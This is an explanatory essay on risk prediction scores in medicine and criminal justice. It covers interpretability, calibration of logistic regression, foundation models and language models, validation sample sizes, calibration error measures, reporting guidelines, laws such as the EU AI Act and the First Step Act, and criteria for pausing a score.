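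The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those with a transparent model then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants got a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of transparency essentially disappeared.

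These participants were members of the public recruited online, with little at stake, and a judge who uses the same short score every day might learn its weaknesses. But the mistake they were shown was noticeable in a single case, unlike most miscalibration. If transparency doesn't reliably help people catch that kind of mistake, there is little reason to expect it to help them catch miscalibration while they are making a decision. It is more likely to help when analysts have time to study a model, as in Rudin's work on the electrical grid.

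### Is it enough that a score works?

Some philosophers doubt that medicine needs interpretable models. In a 2019 paper that *“Just” accuracy?* summarises, London points out that doctors often use a treatment without being able to explain how it works, because they have evidence that it does. He writes that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are common in medicine. In his view, accuracy that tests have confirmed matters most. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* calls this position the "Validation View" and contrasts it with the "Explanation View".

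London's argument fits most of the evidence on calibration. A patient is better off with an opaque score that matches the observed rates than with a transparent one that predicts twice those rates. But his comparison with drugs makes scores look safer than they are. A drug that doctors don't understand has usually been tested in randomised trials that measured its effect on patients. Researchers rarely test a score this way, and a score that was accurate in one hospital can be inaccurate in another.

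Rudin would reject the choice between accuracy and understanding, since she has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. She also distrusts accuracy measured on a fixed set of data, because a model can do well there for a bad reason, as the network that read the word "portable" did. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey by Rudin and colleagues, says that many people who write about the subject have never built or deployed a model, and underestimate how hard it is to persuade anyone to use one. It describes interpretability as a key part of that persuasion.

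Another reply is that institutions owe an explanation to the people they turn down. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that fair procedures for allocating medical resources require explanations, however accurate the model. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, when doctors want to stop treatment, families often end up in dispute with the hospital because they don't know whether the doctors think treatment would fail or are saving the resources for someone else. An opaque prediction makes it harder for families to find out, though the paper allows that better accuracy might outweigh this drawback.

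This reply seems strongest in court. A defendant can challenge a score only if he knows what went into it, and he is better placed than any statistician to notice a wrong entry in his own record. That is a good reason to make bail scores interpretable, even if they were no better calibrated than secret ones.

### Are interpretable models still as accurate?

When Rudin wrote, the main opaque alternatives to interpretable models for data in tables were neural networks and boosted trees. Boosted trees, such as the popular XGBoost and CatBoost, add up the predictions of hundreds of small decision trees. Developers have since introduced another opaque alternative, tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. A hospital gives the network its own records, and the network predicts the risk of new patients without further training.

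In recent comparisons, opaque models tend to separate high-risk from low-risk cases better than interpretable ones, by varying amounts. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tests Rudin's claim directly. Its black box had an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an additive model, an interpretable type that fits a separate curve for each predictor and adds them up. The researchers say that their results "lean the other way" from Rudin. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces a more flexible additive model. It matched or beat XGBoost, an opaque model, on 3 datasets and lost on 11, but it typically closed about a third of the gap between ordinary additive models and XGBoost.

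In hospital data, the gap between interpretable and more complex models varies. *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on eight datasets from a hospital in Jining, China. In one dataset, logistic regression, the standard interpretable method, had an AUC of 0.831, well below 0.883 for CatBoost and 0.887 for TabPFN, a foundation model. In another, logistic regression and CatBoost were nearly equal, at 0.785 and 0.786. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) tested TabPFN and twelve older methods on twelve medical tasks. TabPFN was usually within 0.02 of the best older method, but that method was always a collection of decision trees, never logistic regression.

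Bad calibration can cancel out a small advantage in AUC, but fewer studies compare models on calibration than on AUC. Wu and colleagues report Brier scores, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for an event, 0 for none), so lower is better. Logistic regression and TabPFN both scored 0.192 on one dataset. On another, logistic regression scored 0.134 and TabPFN scored 0.124. Because the Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, we can't tell from these results alone which model was better calibrated.

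*TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured both accuracy and calibration on 160 datasets. All 11 foundation models ranked ahead of XGBoost and the other older methods on accuracy, and all but one also ranked ahead on calibration error. The most accurate foundation model was not the best calibrated. These results are encouraging for modern opaque models, but the benchmark did not include a simple interpretable model.

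Combining several foundation models can undo the benefit. Tanna, Desai and colleagues (2026) found in *Ensembling Tabular Foundation Models* that one common method kept accuracy and AUC competitive but badly damaged calibration by pushing predictions towards 0 and 1.

*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* offers the most useful comparison for Rudin's argument, because it includes a form of logistic regression and uses simulated patients whose true risks are known. In this paper, a model is well calibrated if its average prediction is close to the true average, its intercept is within 0.1 of 0 and its slope is within 0.1 of 1. The table shows how often models built on 3,000 patients met all three criteria.

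| Model | 3% have the event | 10% have the event | 30% have the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | 35–50% | 63–78% | 75–83% |
| TabICLv2 | 1–3% | 8–13% | 29–39% |

Logistic regression did about as well as two of the three foundation models, and none of them was reliable when the event was rare. The foundation models did better on small datasets, especially those with many predictors, where logistic regression gave predictions that were too extreme. This advantage matters because many hospitals have few records.

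TabICLv2 did badly largely because of one setting. Its developers divide the log-odds of every prediction by 0.9, which turns a 10% risk into 8%. When 10% of patients had the event, changing the setting to 1 raised the pass rate from 8–13% to 62–71%. A hospital could easily use the model without knowing that the setting exists. This supports Rudin's worry about hidden details, but the remedy was to change one number, which didn't require understanding the network.

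A companion test to the simulation, using real patients, shows that the type of model matters little when the population changes. In one set of stroke data, 80% of the patients used to build the models had died or were dependent on others, compared with 55% of those used to test them. Every model's predictions were badly wrong, with average errors of 20–22 percentage points. Recalibrating on 500 local patients cut the average error to about 2 points for both logistic regression and foundation models.

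Rudin's claim therefore holds up better for calibration than for discrimination. An institution that chooses logistic regression over a foundation model may rank people slightly less well, but with enough data it need not expect worse calibration. Foundation models may also become easier to interpret. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) changes the last step of a foundation model so that each prediction is a weighted average of outcomes in past cases. The modified model performed as well as ordinary foundation models on 55 datasets. A doctor could see which past patients counted most towards a prediction, although a neural network would still determine which patients were similar.

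### Asking a language model for a risk

Language models such as ChatGPT meet both of Rudin's definitions of a black box when their owners keep them secret, and anyone can ask one to estimate a person's risk. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested 17 language models on American census data. The main task was to use ten facts about a person, such as age and occupation, to predict whether they earned more than $50,000. The language models weren't trained on the task, while logistic regression and XGBoost were trained on data from 1.5 million people.

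The researchers got risk estimates from each language model in two ways. They posed a multiple-choice question and read off the probability the model gave to each answer, or they asked the model to state a number. The table gives the average gap between predicted and observed rates, in percentage points. "Tuned" models have had instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests.

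| Model | AUC, multiple choice | Calibration error, multiple choice | Calibration error, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, untuned | 0.86 | 20 | 27 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.86 | 27 | 25 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, untuned | 0.85 | 17 | 13 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, tuned | 0.85 | 21 | 11 |
| GPT-4o mini, tuned | 0.85 | 24 | 5 |

Logistic regression had an AUC of only 0.79 but a low calibration error of 3 points. XGBoost was better than every language model on both measures, with an AUC of 0.90 and a calibration error that rounded to zero. A bank choosing between Llama and logistic regression by AUC would have chosen Llama, whose scores were far worse calibrated.

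Instruction tuning changed the kind of error the models made. In the multiple-choice test, untuned models gave nearly everyone a probability close to 50%, while tuned models often gave probabilities close to 0% or 100%, even when the facts supplied could not justify such confidence. Llama's AUC was the same after tuning, but the model went from 7 points underconfident to 22 points overconfident. Asking tuned models for a number usually reduced the error but slightly lowered AUC.

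Two tuned models also gave Black people lower scores than Asian people who were equally likely to have a high income. The gap was 17 points for Mixtral 8x22B and 13 points for Yi 34B. A lender using these scores would refuse some Black applicants who were as likely to have a high income as Asian applicants it accepted. Most of the other models showed no gap this large.

All 17 models are old, but later research has found the same effect of tuning. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that instruction tuning made models overconfident regardless of the dataset used. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews evidence that tuned models' stated confidence is better calibrated than their underlying probabilities, but still tends to be too high. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*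 (2026), part of the cause is that most tests give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so training on them rewards confident guessing.

Developers can train models to be better calibrated. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a method in which a model states its confidence along with its answer, and gets a higher reward when that confidence fits whether the answer is correct. Ordinary training for reasoning made calibration substantially worse on new kinds of task, while this method improved it. But these experiments mostly concern a model's confidence that its own answer is right, and a model that has learned to recognise its own mistakes may still not know that a patient's risk is 20%. Cruz and colleagues found at least one well-calibrated model for each of their five census tasks, but it was not the same model each time. A hospital or court would need outcomes for its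 own patients or defendants to know which model to trust.

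## What should be tested and required before a score is used on people?

A hospital or court can test a score, even one with a secret formula, if it has the scores and later outcomes of enough people. Before using the score, it should define the outcome and the decision, test the score on recent local data, and draw the calibration curve with its uncertainty. It should then examine the curve closely at the decision threshold, repeat the checks for important groups, and compute net benefit. The order matters because which errors are dangerous depends on the decision.

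### The outcome and the decision

The institution should first write down which event the score predicts, over what period, and what staff will do to people who score at or above the threshold. In 2024, Van Calster and colleagues advised basing the threshold on the consequences of right and wrong decisions. They also advised testers to identify what staff would do without a score.

Settling this first also makes it easier to avoid misleading measures. The same guidance reviews 32 performance measures and warns against 15, including the share of yes-or-no answers that are correct. When the researchers recalibrated ADNEX, the ovarian tumour score, its probabilities improved but its share of correct answers at the 10% threshold fell, so a hospital relying on that measure would have kept the worse version. The share fell because the recalibrated model caught more cancers but produced more false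 positives, and the measure counts a false positive as heavily as a missed cancer.

### Local and recent data

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that predicts whether adults admitted with COVID-19 will deteriorate or die. It was almost perfectly calibrated on 8,239 London patients, with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.96. The researchers still call for another test, because vaccines and new treatments have been introduced since.

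The people in the test data should resemble those who will get the score, both in their range of risks and in how staff record the predictors. If staff already use the score, cases from before they saw it are better for testing, because decisions influenced by the score may have changed the outcomes. One good test isn't enough. Van Calster and colleagues argued in 2019 that models ideally need continued monitoring wherever they are in use.

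### How many people does a calibration curve need?

Riley and colleagues simulated 100 tests of the COVID-19 model, each on 100 patients, assuming that its predictions were exactly right. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed rate ranged from about 0% to 30%. At a predicted risk of 90%, it ranged from about 60% to 100%. A single test of this size could therefore have led a hospital to reject the model even if its predictions were exactly right.

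The curve therefore needs confidence intervals. A significance test is a poor substitute, because it can miss a serious error in a small sample and detect a trivial one in a huge sample.

The usual advice is to test a score on at least 200 people who had the event and 200 who did not. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on samples drawn repeatedly from a large dataset, and recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. The table shows what 200 events means in practice, assuming that the group in the last column has the same event rate as everyone else.

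| Event rate | People needed | Total needed to check a group that is a tenth of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 500 | 5,000 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| 1% | 20,000 | 200,000 |

Some groups cannot realistically supply the required number of events. Among the Asian women in the 2019 PATTERN data, there was one new arrest for violence in a year's releases. At that rate, it would take 200 years to collect 200 events.

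Riley and colleagues consider the rule only a starting point, because the number needed also depends on how widely the predictions are spread. For the COVID-19 model, where 43% of patients had the event, they calculated that a test needs 949 patients, of whom 408 would have the event. In simulated tests of that size, the curves differed by about 5 to 15 percentage points over most of the range. With 200 events, they differed by 15 to 20 points, which is too much if the threshold is 10%. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) allows for uncertainty about how well the same model will perform, and gives a figure of 1,181 patients.

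An institution with too few records can combine several years or sites, although this may hide differences between them, like the one between New Mexico's two court districts. Van Calster and colleagues accept checking only the intercept and slope in a small dataset. If a group is too small even for that, the institution should describe the score as untested for that group, because failing to find a significant error in 80 people is very weak evidence that the score is right for them.

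### Errors at the threshold

The curve should be most precise around the threshold. If 100 people have scores close to 20% and their real risk is 20%, the observed rate could easily be 8 percentage points too high or too low. With 400 people, the margin is about 4 points, and with 1,600 it is about 2.

Many studies instead report a single average called the expected calibration error, or ECE. Testers calculate it by grouping people by predicted risk, finding the gap between the average prediction and the observed rate in each group, and averaging the gaps, with more weight for larger groups. A score with a low ECE can still have a large error near the threshold used to make decisions. Suppose a hospital with a treatment threshold of 20% tests two scores on the same 1,000 people.

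| People | Real risk | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 5% | 5% | 9% |
| 100 | 8% | 22% | 12% |
| 100 | 30% | 30% | 40% |

Score A is exactly right for 900 people and 14 points too high for the other 100, so its ECE is 1.4 points. Score B is wrong for everyone, and its ECE is 4.6 points. But Score A's error puts those 100 people, whose real risk is 8%, above the threshold. The hospital would treat 200 people, of whom 38 would have the event, and the net benefit would be −0.0025, which is worse than treating no one. With Score B, it would treat only the 100 people who should be treated, for a net benefit of 0.0125.

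### Groups and net benefit

The institution should repeat the same checks for each group it has reason to worry about, with a separate calibration curve for each. Van Calster and colleagues did this with ADNEX for women before and after menopause. It is best to choose the groups before seeing any results, because in a long list of groups a few will look badly calibrated by chance.

Net benefit comes last because it depends on all the earlier choices. A calibrated score can still be uninformative, as Simeone notes in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), so calibration can't replace net benefit. The institution should compare the score with the two usual baselines, and preferably also with what staff do now.

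This test can need fewer people than the calibration curve. For the COVID-19 model, Riley and colleagues calculated that 38 patients would be enough to estimate net benefit with reasonable precision at a threshold of 10%, and 407 at 30%. A hospital could find out that a score is harmful at the threshold it uses well before it had enough patients to draw a precise curve.

### Why the expected calibration error jumps

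Besides hiding errors, the ECE can jump when predictions barely change. Suppose 50 of 100 patients will have an event, and a score gives all 100 a risk of 50%. The score is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. Now suppose a new version gives 50.1% to the patients who will have the event and 49.9% to the rest. Each prediction has moved by only a tenth of a point, but the ECE is now 49.9 points, because everyone given 50.1% has the event and nobody given 49.9% does.

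This example comes from *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025). Sorting the predictions into wider groups doesn't reliably solve the problem. If testers divide the scale from 0% to 100% into ten equal groups, a boundary at 50% separates the two kinds of patient, and the ECE is still 49.9 points. With eleven equal groups, all the patients fall into the middle one and the ECE is zero.

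Without grouping, the ECE is also very hard to estimate. If a score is a precise percentage, almost every patient has a different one, and the observed rate at each value is either 0% or 100%, so even a perfectly calibrated score looks badly wrong. The problem is much smaller for a tool like the Public Safety Assessment, which has only six possible values on each scale. However, someone must first specify what risk each value stands for.

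One proposed remedy is to measure how far a score is from the nearest perfectly calibrated one. This "distance from calibration" can be estimated from a sample and changes only slightly when the score does, but a small distance doesn't guarantee good decisions at a threshold. In an example adapted from Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, 75 of 100 patients will have an event. A score gives those 75 a risk of 74.9% and the other 25 a risk of 75.1%. It differs by only 0.1 percentage points from a calibrated score that gives everyone 75%, but a doctor who uses a treatment threshold of 75% would treat only the 25 patients who don't need it.

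### Measures built on decisions

Rossellini and colleagues want a measure of miscalibration to be testable, meaning that a sample of reasonable size is enough to estimate it, and actionable, meaning that a low value guarantees good decisions. Several recent measures are designed to meet one or both criteria.

In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) ask how much better off a person who trusts the score would be if each prediction were replaced with the actual event rate for that prediction. Suppose half of a forecaster's predictions are 40%, where the real rate is 20%, and half are 60%, where the real rate is 80%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 20 points, but someone who acts on risks above 50% loses nothing, because each prediction is on the same side of 50% as the real rate. Someone who acts on risks above 30% loses by acting on the 40% predictions, because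 the real rate is only 20%.

Calibration decision loss is the largest average loss that trusting the score can cause in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. If it is 0.02, nobody who trusts the score loses more than 0.02 on average, whatever their threshold. It lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE, so with an ECE of 0.05 the loss could be as small as 0.0025 or as large as 0.10. The guarantee is strong, but the measure is as hard to estimate as the ECE.

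Cutoff calibration error, which Rossellini and colleagues propose, is easier to estimate. It is the largest gap, over all ranges of scores (such as 20% to 35%), between the number of events predicted for people in the range and the number that happen, divided by the size of the whole population. For Score A above, it is 0.014, because the score predicts 22 events among the people at 22% and only 8 happen.

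A low calibration error guarantees that an institution could gain little by moving its threshold. If a false positive counts as a loss of t and a false negative as a loss of 1 − t at a threshold of t, no rule that keeps people in score order could reduce the average loss by more than twice the error. Rossellini and colleagues think it reasonable to ignore rules that break this order, since nobody would carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50% but leave it at home when the chance is higher.

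But "low" has to be judged against the net benefit the score can achieve. At a threshold of 20%, Score A's error of 0.014 could reduce net benefit by up to 0.035. The actual loss is 0.015, more than the 0.0125 that a correct score would have gained. A hospital that looked only at the error might have thought the score was safe.

Rossellini and colleagues prove that correcting a score with isotonic regression keeps the cutoff error low if there is enough data. Platt scaling, which corrects a score by adjusting the intercept and slope, can leave a substantial error no matter how much data there is.

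*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no measure can be testable and also protect everyone who acts on the exact predictions. The paper's solution is to have people round the predictions before acting on them. Its measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss, rounds each score to a grid, which is coarser when the score is worse. It then calculates roughly the loss that Hu and Wu describe, ignoring errors smaller than the rounding. People who round in the same way before deciding can lose at most four times the measured value, whatever their decision. Halving the uncertainty of the estimate takes roughly four times as many people, compared with eight times for an ECE with the best choice of groups.

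The rounding is random, which would be hard to accept in court. On a grid with steps of 1/32, a score of 19.7% becomes 18.75% about 70% of the time and 21.875% otherwise. With a threshold of 20%, chance would decide whether the defendant went to jail. Bairaktari and colleagues note that always rounding down keeps both guarantees, although the measure can then jump after tiny changes in the predictions.

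| Measure | What a low value guarantees | Can a sample estimate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | Small losses for anyone who trusts the score | Not reliably, if scores take many values |
| Distance from calibration | A calibrated score is close by, but decisions may be bad | Yes |
| Calibration decision loss | Small losses for anyone who trusts the score | Not reliably, if scores take many values |
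| Cutoff calibration error | Little to gain from moving a threshold | Yes |
| Soft-binned calibration decision loss | Small losses for anyone who rounds the score first | Yes |

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another calibration measure, rankECE, meant to be both testable and actionable. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025), in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, extend the cutoff idea to scores with more than two possible outcomes. They compare the utility users expect from acting on a score with the utility they actually get.

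An institution that uses a score for one fixed decision can require less of it. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves that a decision-maker can act directly on a forecast calibrated for their particular decision, and that a single forecast can meet this standard for several decisions at once. For a hospital with a known threshold, a calibration curve that is precise near the threshold and a net benefit calculation seem sufficient. The general measures should be more useful to a company that sells one score to hundreds of hospitals without knowing their thresholds.

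### What reporting standards ask, and how often studies comply

Medical researchers have agreed on what a study of a prediction model should report. The main checklist, TRIPOD, dates from 2015 and has 22 items, including calibration and an explanation of the sample size. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) updated it to cover both regression and machine learning. A companion tool, PROBAST+AI, helps reviewers judge whether a study's methods are likely to have biased its results. According to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, the tool has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it.

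Compliance with reporting guidelines is poor. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 53 studies that had developed and externally validated COVID-19 models. Studies of conventional models met 38.1% of the TRIPOD items on average, and studies of machine learning models met 28.4% of the TRIPOD+AI items. No study fully reported how it had calculated its sample size. Most of the machine learning studies appeared before TRIPOD+AI existed, which put them at a disadvantage in the comparison. The scoring was also strict, because an item counted only if every part of it was present.

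Other reviews show that studies often don't assess calibration at all. Of the 28 studies of muscle loss in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Models for the Detection and Prediction of Sarcopenia*, only 10 assessed calibration, 6 included a decision curve, and none met every applicable TRIPOD+AI item. In *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, failure to assess calibration was the most common concern about methods, and only 11 of 91 studies mentioned following TRIPOD. Results were more favourable in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, where 28 studies met 60% of the TRIPOD+AI items on average. But nearly all of them did well on items such as the title and objectives, and only 4 covered model updating.

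A study can follow every item of TRIPOD+AI and still report a badly calibrated model, because the items only cover how researchers report their results. A hospital should treat a missing calibration curve as a reason not to buy a score, and if there is a curve, it has to check it.

### What the law requires

Laws on risk scores rarely mention calibration. Some require predictive validity, which usually means that the predicted outcome is more common among people with higher scores. Others don't require any particular kind of accuracy.

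The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies several kinds of score as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare or benefits, those that rank emergency patients, and some that police use to assess the risk of reoffending. Developers of high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, state in the instructions what it is and how they measured it, and monitor the system after it is sold. Institutions that use the system must also monitor it, and suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. But the Act doesn't specify a measure of accuracy. A developer could apparently report an AUC and leave out calibration, so in practice the Act requires predictive validity at most.

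The Act originally required most of these duties to start in August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to start in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Institutions should check the current consolidated text for their date.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that doctors can review the basis for each recommendation themselves, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. This condition requires neither calibration nor predictive validity. It depends on doctors to catch the software's mistakes, which the clinicians in the University of Michigan experiment often failed to do even when they had explanations.

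A 2024 federal rule under the Affordable Care Act forbids healthcare providers to discriminate through the tools they use to support decisions about care. Providers must make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The rule doesn't require calibration or predictive validity either. The duty to find such tools might not have covered the software that predicted costs instead of illness, because it did not use race as an input, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

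The First Step Act comes closest to requiring calibration. Every year, the Attorney General must review and statistically validate PATTERN, the federal prison risk tool. The review must also compare reoffending rates among prisoners in the same risk category, including those from different demographic groups, and look for unwarranted disparities. This checks whether the same score means the same risk in each group. The Act doesn't require predicted probabilities to match observed rates, and PATTERN doesn't give probabilities. The Act also doesn't set a threshold above which the government must fix a disparity, which may help explain why the same racial gaps appear in review after review.

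A 2019 California law requires agencies that use pretrial risk tools to validate them at least once every three years. Agencies must test how accurately and reliably a tool predicts missed hearings and new offences, and whether it is biased by gender, race or ethnicity. They could probably meet the accuracy requirement by reporting AUCs alone, without testing calibration.

A legislature could require calibration with a short law that made institutions publish the observed event rate at each score, with its uncertainty, for everyone scored and for each large enough group. This would cost little once an institution had collected the outcomes for its validation study, and it would give judges and doctors the number they need.

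### When to pause or withdraw a score

Before launch, an institution should decide what results would make it stop using the score and who has the authority to stop it. Once staff depend on a score, it is easy to find reasons to wait for more data.

Some events justify pausing the use of a score even before any new outcomes arrive. Staff may discover that the software reads missing records as zeros, as in Allegheny County, or that someone printed the wrong points, as with PATTERN. The supplier may change the model or one of its settings. A court may start sending reminders of court dates, or a hospital may change how it defines a disease. In each case the old test no longer applies, so the institution should check the score again before relying on it.

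Other pauses depend on outcomes. Suppose a hospital does a biopsy if the predicted risk of cancer is at least 20%. It looks back at 400 patients with scores between 20% and 25% and finds that 60 of them (15%) had cancer, with a confidence interval of about 11.5% to 18.5%. The whole interval is below the threshold, so the hospital should stop using these scores to decide on biopsies until it has corrected them. If 72 had cancer, the interval would be about 14% to 22%, and the hospital could reasonably continue while it collected more data.

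Courts could set a stricter rule and not use a score for detention until the whole interval is above the detention threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and 55 of 100 earlier defendants with the highest score had a new arrest after release, which gives an interval of about 45% to 65%. On expected value alone, the court could detain people who get that score, since 55% is its best estimate and the threshold already takes the harm of detention into account. The stricter rule would prevent this because part of the interval is below 50%. The reason for the rule is that the state usually has to justify jailing someone.

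If the institution can't correct a paused score, or can't get the outcome data it needs to try, it should withdraw the score, at least for the affected group or decision.

Staff also need to know what to do without the score. A hospital can go back to whichever default has the higher net benefit, and a court can release more people and remind them of their court dates. People already affected by the faulty score should get a new decision if it can still help them.
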